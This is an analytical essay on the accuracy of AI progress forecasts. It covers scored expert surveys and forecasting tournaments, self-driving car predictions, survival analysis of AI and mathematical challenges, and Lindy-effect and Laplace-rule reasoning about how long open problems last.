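| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
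| Match the best students in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |

Alexander counted six milestones that the 2016 researchers had placed too early and six that they had placed too late. He was especially impressed by the essay forecast, which was exactly right. But Grace and colleagues' own estimate, which combines both versions of the question, was 2026, so the forecast's accuracy depends on which estimate is used.

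Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, used a fairer method. He took all 32 milestones and asked how many the researchers had expected within five and a half years. The answer was about nine, and ten had happened. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

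B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score means more accurate forecasts. Giving an event a 10 percent chance adds 0.81 to the sum if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it one and a half times sooner.

The researchers were much better at judging how many milestones would fall than which ones. Someone who gave every milestone the same 31 percent chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.215, almost as good as their 0.21. (Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down, which probably made them look a little worse than they were.)

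The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. Nine milestones had been met by 2023, all before the median forecast date. Three had already been met when the survey went out, including poker, which the researchers surveyed still expected to take until 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five more, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

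This result was partly unavoidable, because every median date in Alexander's 2022 table was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have been late in 2023. Eight of the nine milestones are better evidence of a real error, because the researchers had given each less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon. Well-calibrated forecasts would have produced about three such surprises among 32 milestones, although the five met by ChatGPT were hardly independent of one another.

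Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a wait that sounds reasonable, such as five years for a task of medium difficulty, and give the same wait whenever someone asks. If they did only this, their forecast dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, compared with no movement if they had kept their original dates. The median movement was three years. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the forecast dates for 15 of 18 comparable milestones had moved later since 2016, even though AI had improved greatly.

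Researchers surveyed in 2023 moved their forecasts for the 32 repeated milestones an average of one year earlier, but their forecasts for mathematics were still far too late. One new task was to solve, without human help, one of a list of long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. They gave AI an even chance of doing this within 27 years, and OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof in less than three. Another milestone, routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals, had a median forecast of 43 years in 2016 and 22 in 2023. It is harder to score because the system must also choose which theorems to prove.

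### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the website Hypermind to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, on which the best score was then 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 13 percent by June 2022, 21 percent a year later and 52 percent by 2025. Steinhardt found these forecasts surprisingly optimistic.

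| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 57% | 68% |

Both results were far outside the range the forecasters had considered likely. After one year, the score on MATH was almost as high as they had expected it to be after four. In the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) called the progress much faster than predicted. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. A participant commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* thought this might explain the miss on MMLU but not the one on MATH.

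The best published score on MATH was 6.9 percent until Google's Minerva set a new record in the last days of June 2022. If the contest had closed a month earlier, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. Progress on one benchmark can come in a single jump, so the result on one closing date is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and did well. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, AI experts in another tournament also did quite well on these benchmarks, although Steinhardt had previously thought experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did.

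### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran that tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

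Experts underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

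The median superforecaster expected a machine to win gold at the mathematical olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025, less than three years after the forecasts were made. The median superforecaster had expected a wait of about 13 years.

Longterm Wiki takes the two averages as a sign that superforecasters systematically underestimate AI progress, but four questions are weak evidence for that. All four depended on language models improving quickly after 2022, so a forecaster who didn't expect this would probably have missed on all of them, which makes the misses closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

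### Self-driving cars

Forecasts about driving erred the other way. The table gives four well-known ones.

| Forecast | Promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: a ride service using cars without steering wheels | 2021 | Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022 |
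| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip that year |
| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

How wrong these forecasts were depends on what each one predicted. Brin expected a wait of five years and it took eight, a smaller error than Simon's. Ford missed its own forecast of a driverless ride service by 2021, but Waymo had opened one by then. Musk's forecasts required cars to drive themselves across a continent or in enormous numbers. As of December 2026, no car could drive itself everywhere a person can drive.

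One would expect this pattern if early success on easy roads misled people about how well cars would cope with rare situations. A car that handles 99 percent of a journey is impressive in a demonstration but still needs a driver, while a program that solves half the problems on a mathematics test scores 50 percent.

The forecasters also had products to sell, and researchers who did not were more cautious. In 2016 these researchers gave an even chance that machines would drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and in later surveys they put the date further off. As of December 2026 none of these dates has passed, so it is too early to call the forecasts wrong.

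### Why a list of misses cannot measure bias

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions, six of them by Musk. Recent misses cluster in subjects including driving, general AI and job losses. The collection is useful, but it includes only predictions whose deadline passed before the predicted event happened, so every entry would be too optimistic even if forecasters as a whole had no bias.

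A list of missed deadlines includes only forecasts that were too early, such as Simon's ten years for chess. A list of things that machines did sooner than experts expected includes only forecasts that were too late, such as Piet Hut's guess of a hundred years for Go. Neither list can show whether experts are usually too early or too late. If 100 people made forecasts, and half were too early and half too late, each list would contain 50 forecasts that all missed in the same direction.

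Long forecasts create the opposite problem. If someone in 2023 predicted that a famous problem would be solved in 2050, events by 2026 could prove the forecast too slow but not too fast. Anyone who scores only the milestones that have been met will therefore find that people underestimated AI, for the same reason that recently declared challenges have short waits if they have already been solved. Levermore's remedy is to choose a date, add up the probabilities that forecasters gave to each milestone being met by then, and compare the total with the number met.

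A fair sample of forecasts also has to be fixed before anyone knows the answers, with precise wording and no forecasts dropped later. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus, and Prieto (2023) later checked them for bias and accuracy in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. By contrast, *2025 in AI predictions* gathers what its author calls a convenience sample of that year's predictions.

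Even a complete record of forecasts may not show whether they tended to be too early or too late. The State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of these predictions say that something will happen within twelve months, so they can be wrong by expecting it too soon but not by expecting it too late. They also give no probabilities, so there is no way to judge whether a 48 percent hit rate is good.

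Metaculus records probabilities, which allows a better comparison between forecasts and outcomes. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but their advantage was about 30 percent smaller on the AI questions. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or the site's AI questions may be harder than its other questions.

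### Forecasts scored in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025, which Epoch AI analysed in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

Some 2025 forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The score rose to 74.5 percent, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). Respondents to the 2025 survey also forecast too high a score on this test, 88 percent by the end of the year.

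The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), but they have underestimated the pace of progress on several questions. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test's problems change, so later scores could be lower.

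In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR's measure of task length, at an 80 percent success rate, would be at the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The measure had already risen by more than four fifths of the expected gain, with over seven months of the year left.

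AI specialists have made similar errors. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* scores ten forecasts that its author made that January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks already looked too low. The author had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer, the author thought this forecast was wrong too, although its wording turned out to be ambiguous.

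## Survival analysis of AI challenges

Survival analysis of ten well-known AI challenges gives a median wait of about 19 years, while counting only the solved challenges gives 8 years. The method's simplest forecasts assume that conditions stay the same, but conditions clearly changed in 2026.

### The survival function and the hazard

Let T be the waiting time of a challenge. The survival function is the share of challenges still open at age t:

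S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard in year t is the chance that a challenge falls during that year, given that it was open when the year began:

h(t) = [S(t − 1) − S(t)] / S(t − 1)

Suppose machines meet 20 of 100 challenges in the first year and 8 of the remaining 80 in the second. The hazard is 20 percent in the first year and 10 percent in the second. After two years, 72 challenges remain unmet, so S(2) is 72 percent. This equals the product of the chances of lasting each year, 0.8 × 0.9.

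The Kaplan-Meier estimate extends this multiplication to data in which some waits have not ended:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over all ages tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of challenges that machines met at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that had lasted at least that long. A challenge that is still open counts toward nᵢ up to its present age.

### Ten challenges worked by hand

The table applies the formula to seven solved challenges and three open ones, with ages as of early December 2026. The challenges cover a wide range of subjects and dates but are not a random sample.

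| Age in years | Challenge | Outcome | Number that lasted this long | Multiply by | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | MMLU, expert level | Met | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5.0 | 1971 speech targets | Met | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 5.1 | ARC-AGI-1 | Met | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 8.3 | Winograd schemas | Met | 7 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 12.9 | Driving anywhere | Open | 6 | – | 60% |
| 18.6 | No-limit poker | Met | 5 | 4/5 | 48% |
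| 24 | Strict Turing test | Open | 4 | – | 48% |
| 29.3 | Robot football | Open | 3 | – | 48% |
| 31 | Go | Met | 2 | 1/2 | 24% |
| 39.5 | Chess | Met | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The median wait, the age at which the share of challenges still open first drops below half, is 18.6 years. Excluding the three open challenges lowers the median to 8.3 years, the fourth of seven waits, and lowers the share still open after 20 years from 48 to 29 percent. The difference is this large because all three open challenges have already lasted longer than most of the solved ones.

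An estimate from only ten challenges is very rough. The standard error at 18.6 years is about 16 percentage points, so the true share could easily be from 16 to 80 percent. Adding P versus NP, which has stood for 55 years, would raise the median to 31 years. The method also assumes that open challenges are as likely to be met as others that have stood as long. This assumption is doubtful for robot football, which needs better robot bodies as well as better programs.

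The median is not a forecast of how long a new benchmark will last either. The podcast host in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* said that most benchmarks now saturate within months, and very good ones in a year or two.

### Constant, rising and falling hazard

With a constant hazard h, the survival function is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

If the hazard h is constant, the average wait is 1/h, and machines meet half the challenges within ln 2 / h, or about 0.69/h. The ten challenges stood for a total of 177 years, and machines met seven of them, so the best estimate of a constant hazard is 7/177, or 4 percent a year. Leaving out the three unmet challenges would raise the estimate to 6 percent.

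A slightly longer formula allows the hazard to change with age. If m is the median wait,

S(t) = 2^(−(t/m)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises as a challenge ages if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. The next table gives the chance that a challenge will be met in the next ten years when the median wait is 20 years.

| Hazard | New challenge | Has stood 20 years | Has stood 40 years |
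|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 39% | 14% | 11% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 16% | 58% | 79% |

If the hazard is constant, a challenge's age does not help predict how much longer it will stand. A rising hazard would make sense where progress accumulates, as in chess, where faster computers brought programs closer to the champion every decade. A falling hazard would make sense if machines meet the easy challenges early and the hard ones remain, even if each challenge's own chance of being met never changes.

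People often assume a constant hazard because it is simple. Toby Ord, for example, used it as a starting point for how AI agents' success rates drop on longer tasks. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that newer analysis changed his mind, since an agent's risk of failing seems to fall as it gets further into a task. That result concerns time within one task, so it is not evidence about how the hazard for a challenge changes over the years.

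The hazard for the ten challenges, meaning the yearly probability that an unsolved one would be solved, was about 5 percent during their first decade and 3 percent afterwards. Only seven were solved, so that difference could easily be due to chance, and we can't tell from these ten whether the hazard changes as a challenge ages.

### Three studies of mathematical conjectures

The closest existing studies concern conjectures that people posed for other people. In the first, published in New Scientist in December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate that P versus NP had roughly a 50 percent chance of being solved by 2024. One reader objected that they had looked only at solved problems. A later letter argued that past waiting times are a guide to future ones only if conditions stay the same, and that the number of mathematicians and the quality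 of their tools had grown.

Hisano and Sornette recount this dispute in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) and try to do better. They used 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been solved by January 2012. A constant solution rate of 0.01 a year fitted reasonably well, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years.

They also found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 percent a year, roughly as fast as the world's population. Because of right truncation, this growth shortens the waits among solved conjectures. If new conjectures grow at rate a and the true distribution of waits is f(τ), the distribution among solved ones is proportional to

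exp(−aτ) × f(τ)

With a = 0.02 and a true rate of 0.01 per year, the rate estimated from solved conjectures alone is 0.03. Their average wait is 33 years, whereas the true average is 100. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960, the first four of which took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years. Such a list is not enough to estimate a survival function because it leaves out conjectures that are still open.

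Hisano and Sornette found that three other distributions fitted almost as well as the constant rate, and the list seemed to be missing many conjectures that people had solved within a few decades. They decided that they could not draw a meaningful conclusion because conditions had changed too much and the data were too few.

They nevertheless offered 41 percent as a best guess for P versus NP by 2024. They write that this allows for the growing number of mathematicians, but it is also what a constant rate of 0.01 gives for the 53 years from 1971:

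1 − exp(−0.53) = 0.41

By 2012 the problem had been open for 41 years. At a constant rate of 1 percent a year, the chance that it would be solved in the next 12 years was 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. It was still open in 2024, which is unsurprising under any of these probabilities.

The third study, Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes a Kaplan-Meier estimate based on conjectures that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. A constant hazard of about 0.6 percent a year, or a half-life of 117 years, fitted the curve closely. This rate is well below Hisano and Sornette's 1 percent, although both studies started from Wikipedia.

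Bergal warns that the sample contains only conjectures people remember. They may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it or because it was unusually hard, and these biases push the estimate in opposite directions. She suggests using the result as a starting point for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical problems.

### Testing the constant rate against 2026

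The seven Millennium Prize problems provide a simple test of a constant hazard rate. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, by the start of 2026. A hazard of 1 percent a year for each problem predicts 1.6 solutions by then, close to the actual count. Two more problems, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, were solved in 2026. At that hazard, with six problems open, the chance of two or more solutions in a given year was about one in 700.

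However, people are testing 2026 because something surprising happened that year. The chance of at least one year this surprising since 2000 was about 4 percent.

A list fixed in advance is a better test. Thomas Bloom chose the 68 conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős in August 2026, when all were open, and people and machines had solved at least 18 by 24 November. At a rate of 1 percent a year, they would have been expected to solve about 0.2 in that time. Erdős's conjectures may always have been solved faster than the famous ones on Wikipedia, but hardly a hundred times faster, because then few would have stayed open for decades.

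*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) shows the change month by month. The survey used an AI model to read 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between March and 20 August 2026. The model looked for statements that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as constructing a proof. The papers with such statements mentioned 717 named open problems, and the model labelled 510 of them fully resolved.

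Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest resolved problems with a known date, posed between 1913 and 1989. The table sorts them by the month the paper appeared.

| Month in 2026 | Share of all papers with substantive AI use | Problems from the list of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.4% | 2 |
| April | 2.2% | 2 |
| May | 3.1% | 9 |
| June | 4.1% | 4 |
| July | 7.3% | 13 |
| August, to the 20th | 14.1% | 20 |

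The monthly number rose tenfold from March to August, although the problems were only five months older. With a constant hazard, it should have stayed about the same.

The labels are based on the authors' own descriptions, and some are wrong or too generous. The oldest entry, for example, is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which has had a proof since 1948. The 71 percent of problems labelled resolved is not a success rate, because people seldom write papers about failed attempts. But these faults affect every month, so they are unlikely to explain the increase.

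The share of papers with substantive AI use also rose tenfold. In both March and August, about 3 percent of these papers reported solving one of the 50 problems. Much of the increase within these months therefore came from more mathematicians using AI, rather than from each of them succeeding more often. (The two are connected, since better models attract more users.)

### A period effect

These results point to a period effect, in which the hazard is not just a function of age but a product,

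h(age, date) = h₀(age) × g(date)

and g rose sharply in 2026. If age were responsible, problems posed over a span of 76 years would all have had to reach a critical age within a few months of one another.

The ten AI challenges show an earlier and weaker effect. Before 2016 they had stood for about 131 years in total, and machines had met two of them, a hazard of 1.5 percent a year. From 2016 they stood for another 46 years in total, and machines met five, a hazard of 11 percent a year. If the hazard had been constant, five or more of the seven successes would fall in the later period less than 2 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because 2016 is a convenient place to divide the data, just before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Two of the five challenges met in the later period were also tests declared after 2016, which may differ in kind from the older challenges.

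Statistics alone can't fully separate these explanations. A challenge's age is the current date minus its declaration date, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed. The argument for a period effect also depends on knowing that better models arrived at that time.

The effect did not reach every challenge. The strict Turing test, robot football and driving anywhere are still open. Within mathematics, Quanta Magazine reported in August that AI's greatest successes had come on Erdős's problems, and 14 of the 50 problems in Jin and colleagues' table are connected with him. AI made a substantive contribution to 11.7 percent of papers in combinatorics, one of his main subjects, but to only 2.2 percent of papers on partial differential equations, the field that includes Navier-Stokes.

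Past records on a benchmark cannot reveal that a new kind of model is about to arrive, so a forecast based on them can easily miss the change it brings. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,552 record-breaking scores on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They found that improvements on a benchmark tend to shrink as records accumulate, and concluded that benchmarks were far from saturation and that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible. Their model's predictions were more accurate than assuming that scores would not improve at all.

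### Many solutions from a few models

The usual error margins are calculated as if each challenge were met independently of the others, but in 2026 a few models solved many problems at once. For example, OpenAI's 372 results from October all came from one model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

Similarly, 20 of the 50 entries in Jin and colleagues' list name a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and all 20 date from July and August. OpenAI's systems appear in 60 percent of all papers that disclosed using AI.

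A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for mathematical problems, but even a value of 0.1 would reduce 372 results to the equivalent of about ten. They are overwhelming evidence that this model could solve many open problems. They are much weaker evidence about how many problems next year's models will solve.

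AI systems also tend to meet several benchmarks at around the same time, partly because new methods spread from one field to another. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that researchers applied image-recognition networks to text, and later applied language networks to images. Solutions in mathematics may have a similar effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could use them to do all sorts of new things.

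One remedy is to measure the common cause directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a project by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of ability and uses it to detect sudden accelerations in progress. A survival model could use such a scale in place of the calendar date, making a challenge's hazard depend on how good the best AI models are. The survival model would still need a forecast of how quickly AI models will improve.

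### Abandoned challenges

Some challenges end because people stop trying. Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, and only 1,935 (51 percent) had results from three or more dates. They call a benchmark disbanded from the year of its last reported result.

Statisticians call abandonment a competing outcome, because a challenge that people have abandoned will probably never be recorded as met. The share of challenges met by year t is then

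I(t) = Σ S(u − 1) × h_met(u), over all years u up to t

where S is now the share that machines have not met and people have not abandoned. Suppose that every year machines meet 20 percent of the active challenges and people abandon another 20 percent. After five years, machines have met 46 percent, people have abandoned 46 percent and 8 percent are still active. A Kaplan-Meier estimate that treats the abandoned challenges as merely open would put the share met at 67 percent. That answers a different question, namely how many machines would have met if nobody had given up, and it is right only if the abandoned challenges were no harder than the rest.

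Studies of benchmarks still in use omit the tests people have dropped, which may well have been harder or easier than those that remain. People drop some tests because nobody makes progress on them, and others because the scores are already so high that there is nothing left to learn. Akhtar and colleagues, for instance, left out tests without an up-to-date leaderboard, including the well-known BIG-Bench.

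Abandoned benchmarks are also hard to identify. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape, and 241 most resembled a long flat stretch followed by a jump. Classifying those benchmarks as abandoned during the flat stretch would have been wrong. The data also captured only about a third of all record-breaking results, so some benchmarks that seem abandoned were probably still in use.

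Among the game challenges, full Dota 2, with all 117 heroes, was clearly abandoned. The strict Turing test could also end unsolved when Kapor and Kurzweil's bet expires.

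## Does a challenge that has stood long tend to stand longer?

A challenge that has stood for decades is probably harder than average, so someone who knows only its age should expect it to outlast a new one. This is the Lindy effect, in which expected remaining life grows in proportion to age. By this reasoning, the Riemann hypothesis, 166 years old at the start of 2026, had a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved that year. The estimated further wait for P versus NP ranges from one year to 55, depending on how one measures age.

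### From comedians to the Pareto distribution

The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss show business. In 1964 Albert Goldman reported their belief that a television comedian has a fixed stock of material, so the more often he appears, the sooner his career ends. In 1982 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot used the name for almost the opposite idea, that the more work a person has produced, the more we should expect to follow. Nassim Taleb extended it in 2012 to anything without a natural limit on its life. He wrote that if a book has been in print for forty years, he expects it to stay in print for another forty.

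The effect follows from the Pareto distribution, in which the share of things that last beyond age t is

S(t) = (m / t)^α

Here m is the shortest possible life, and a larger α means that fewer things last a long time. The chance that something of age a lasts at least another s years is S(a + s) / S(a), or

(a / (a + s))^α

With α = 1, this equals one half when s = a, so a challenge's median remaining life equals its present age. A challenge that has stood for 20 years has a 1 in 2 chance of standing another 20, a 1 in 3 chance of another 40 and a 1 in 4 chance of another 60. The hazard is α/t, which for α = 1 is 5 percent a year at age 20 and 2.5 percent at age 40.

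Other exponents give very different forecasts for the same 20-year-old challenge.

| α | Median remaining life | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 years | infinite |
| 1 | 20 years | infinite |
| 2 | 8 years | 20 years |

The averages for the first two are infinite because a few enormously long lives dominate them.

Iddo Eliazar proved the converse in 2017, and *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) adapts his proof to signals from alien civilisations. The average remaining life at age t is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t). Suppose it always equals p times the age, so that the area is p × t × S(t). Differentiating both sides gives

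−S(t) = p S(t) + p t S′(t)

The hazard, −S′(t)/S(t), is therefore (1 + 1/p)/t, which only a Pareto distribution with α = 1 + 1/p has. Taleb's rule needs α = 2 if it describes averages and α = 1 if it describes medians, so it cannot be true of both for the same things.

### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the α = 1 rule differently. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he had a 50 percent chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over, so its future would be three times as long as its past, and by the end its future would be a third as long as its past. He therefore gave even odds that the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.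 Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993).

The same reasoning gives a 95 percent range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Gott tested this on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their ranges. Of the 313 world leaders then in power, about 94 percent left office within theirs. The tests support the formula, but the ranges are too wide to be very useful. For a 30-year-old challenge, the range runs from nine months to 1,170 years.

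Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argued that Gott's reasoning holds only for an observer who does not know the age. An observer who knows it should start from their existing beliefs about how long such things last, then rule out durations shorter than the present age. This gives Gott's rule only if the observer has no idea of a typical timescale. For a woman turning fifty, for example, the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150.

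Caves suggested testing the formula on the 24 dogs his colleagues owned. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replied that it would work for the whole group, but nobody should apply it only to the youngest or oldest dogs. He also would not use it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see a marriage begin. He accepted that records of similar cases can give narrower ranges.

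Both of Gott's exceptions apply to AI challenges. People usually hear of a benchmark when it comes out, so they don't observe it at a random point in its life, and P versus NP is famous partly because it is one of the older open problems. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raised a further problem: more people take an interest in a goal as it gets closer. If their number keeps doubling at a steady rate, about half of all the people who ever ask when the goal will be met ask during the last doubling period before it is. A typical observer should then expect a much shorter wait than the goal's age suggests.

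### A mixture of easy and hard challenges

Ord (2023) showed in *The Lindy Effect* that the Lindy effect can arise even if no item becomes more durable with age. Each item can have a constant hazard, as long as the hazards differ between items.

Suppose there are 100 challenges, 50 easy and 50 hard. In any year, machines have a 20 percent chance of meeting a given easy challenge and a 2 percent chance of meeting a given hard one.

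| Age in years | Easy ones left | Hard ones left | Chance that one falls in the next year | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 11% | 8 years |
| 10 | 5 | 41 | 4.1% | 28 years |
| 20 | 1 | 33 | 2.3% | 33 years |
| 40 | 0 | 22 | 2.0% | 34 years |

The hazard fell because the easy challenges dropped out, not because any challenge in the table became harder. After about 20 years, almost all the remaining challenges are hard, and the hazard no longer depends on a challenge's age.

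For the effect to continue indefinitely, some hazards must be arbitrarily close to zero. Ord works out the case in which the hazard is equally likely to take any value from 0 to K. The share still open is then

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt)

The exponential term soon becomes negligible and leaves 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with α = 1. The result still holds if every item's hazard rises as a power of its age, such as its square, but not if the hazards rise exponentially.

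Ord attributes the change to the observer, who learns that an old item was probably robust all along. Taleb had instead emphasised things that grow stronger under stress. Ord's explanation is much more plausible for AI challenges, because a theorem does not become harder to prove when others fail, though a reputation for difficulty may put some people off.

Survival data alone cannot show which explanation is right. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) likewise argues that results across many tasks cannot show whether an agent's risk of failing really falls during a task or some tasks are easier than others, but that repeated runs can.

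Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on Erdős's conjectures. The model solved problem 74 in all six attempts and failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 7 percent, the chance of solving a given problem six times out of six would be less than one in a million. The conjectures clearly differ in difficulty for the same model.

There is less evidence that AI challenges as a group follow the Lindy rule. With α = 1, the share of challenges still open should halve whenever their age doubles. In the survival estimate for ten well-known challenges, 75 percent of those open after 5 years were still open after 10, and 80 percent of those open after 10 were still open after 20. None lasted 40 years, but that figure depends only on Go and chess. Hisano and Sornette, and later Bergal, found that a constant hazard fitted mathematical conjectures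 reasonably well, which would mean that a conjecture's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will stay open.

### Laplace's rule and Davidson's priors

Two centuries ago Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely a run of identical results is to end. He imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of black ones, and treated every share as equally likely. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is

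1 / (n + 2)

The chance of at least m more white balls is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), which is one half when m = n + 1. This is the Lindy rule with draws in place of years. It is also another case of Ord's mixture, because the chance of a black ball stays fixed while the observer's estimate of it changes.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt gives about a 20 percent chance of success by 2036.

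He then explained why that figure is unreliable. Laplace's rule gives an ambitious research project a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten years, which is absurd. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. The chance of success within ten years is 83 percent with two-year attempts and 99 percent with one-month attempts.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first attempt, 1/N, by looking at similar projects. In the simplest version, the chance on the next attempt after n failures is

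1 / (N + n)

and the median number of further attempts is N + n − 1. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Davidson preferred an N of about 300 for yearly attempts, which lowers the chance of success by 2036 from 20 to 4 percent. With a large N, a few decades of failure hardly change the forecast.

He also measured attempts by effort instead of calendar years. Counting each 1 percent increase in the total work done by AI researchers as an attempt raised his central estimate from 4 to 8 percent. Using the computing power that goes into AI systems instead raised it to 15 percent. Both estimates were higher because he expected these quantities to grow quickly, which would mean many attempts by 2036.

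### Three clocks for three open challenges

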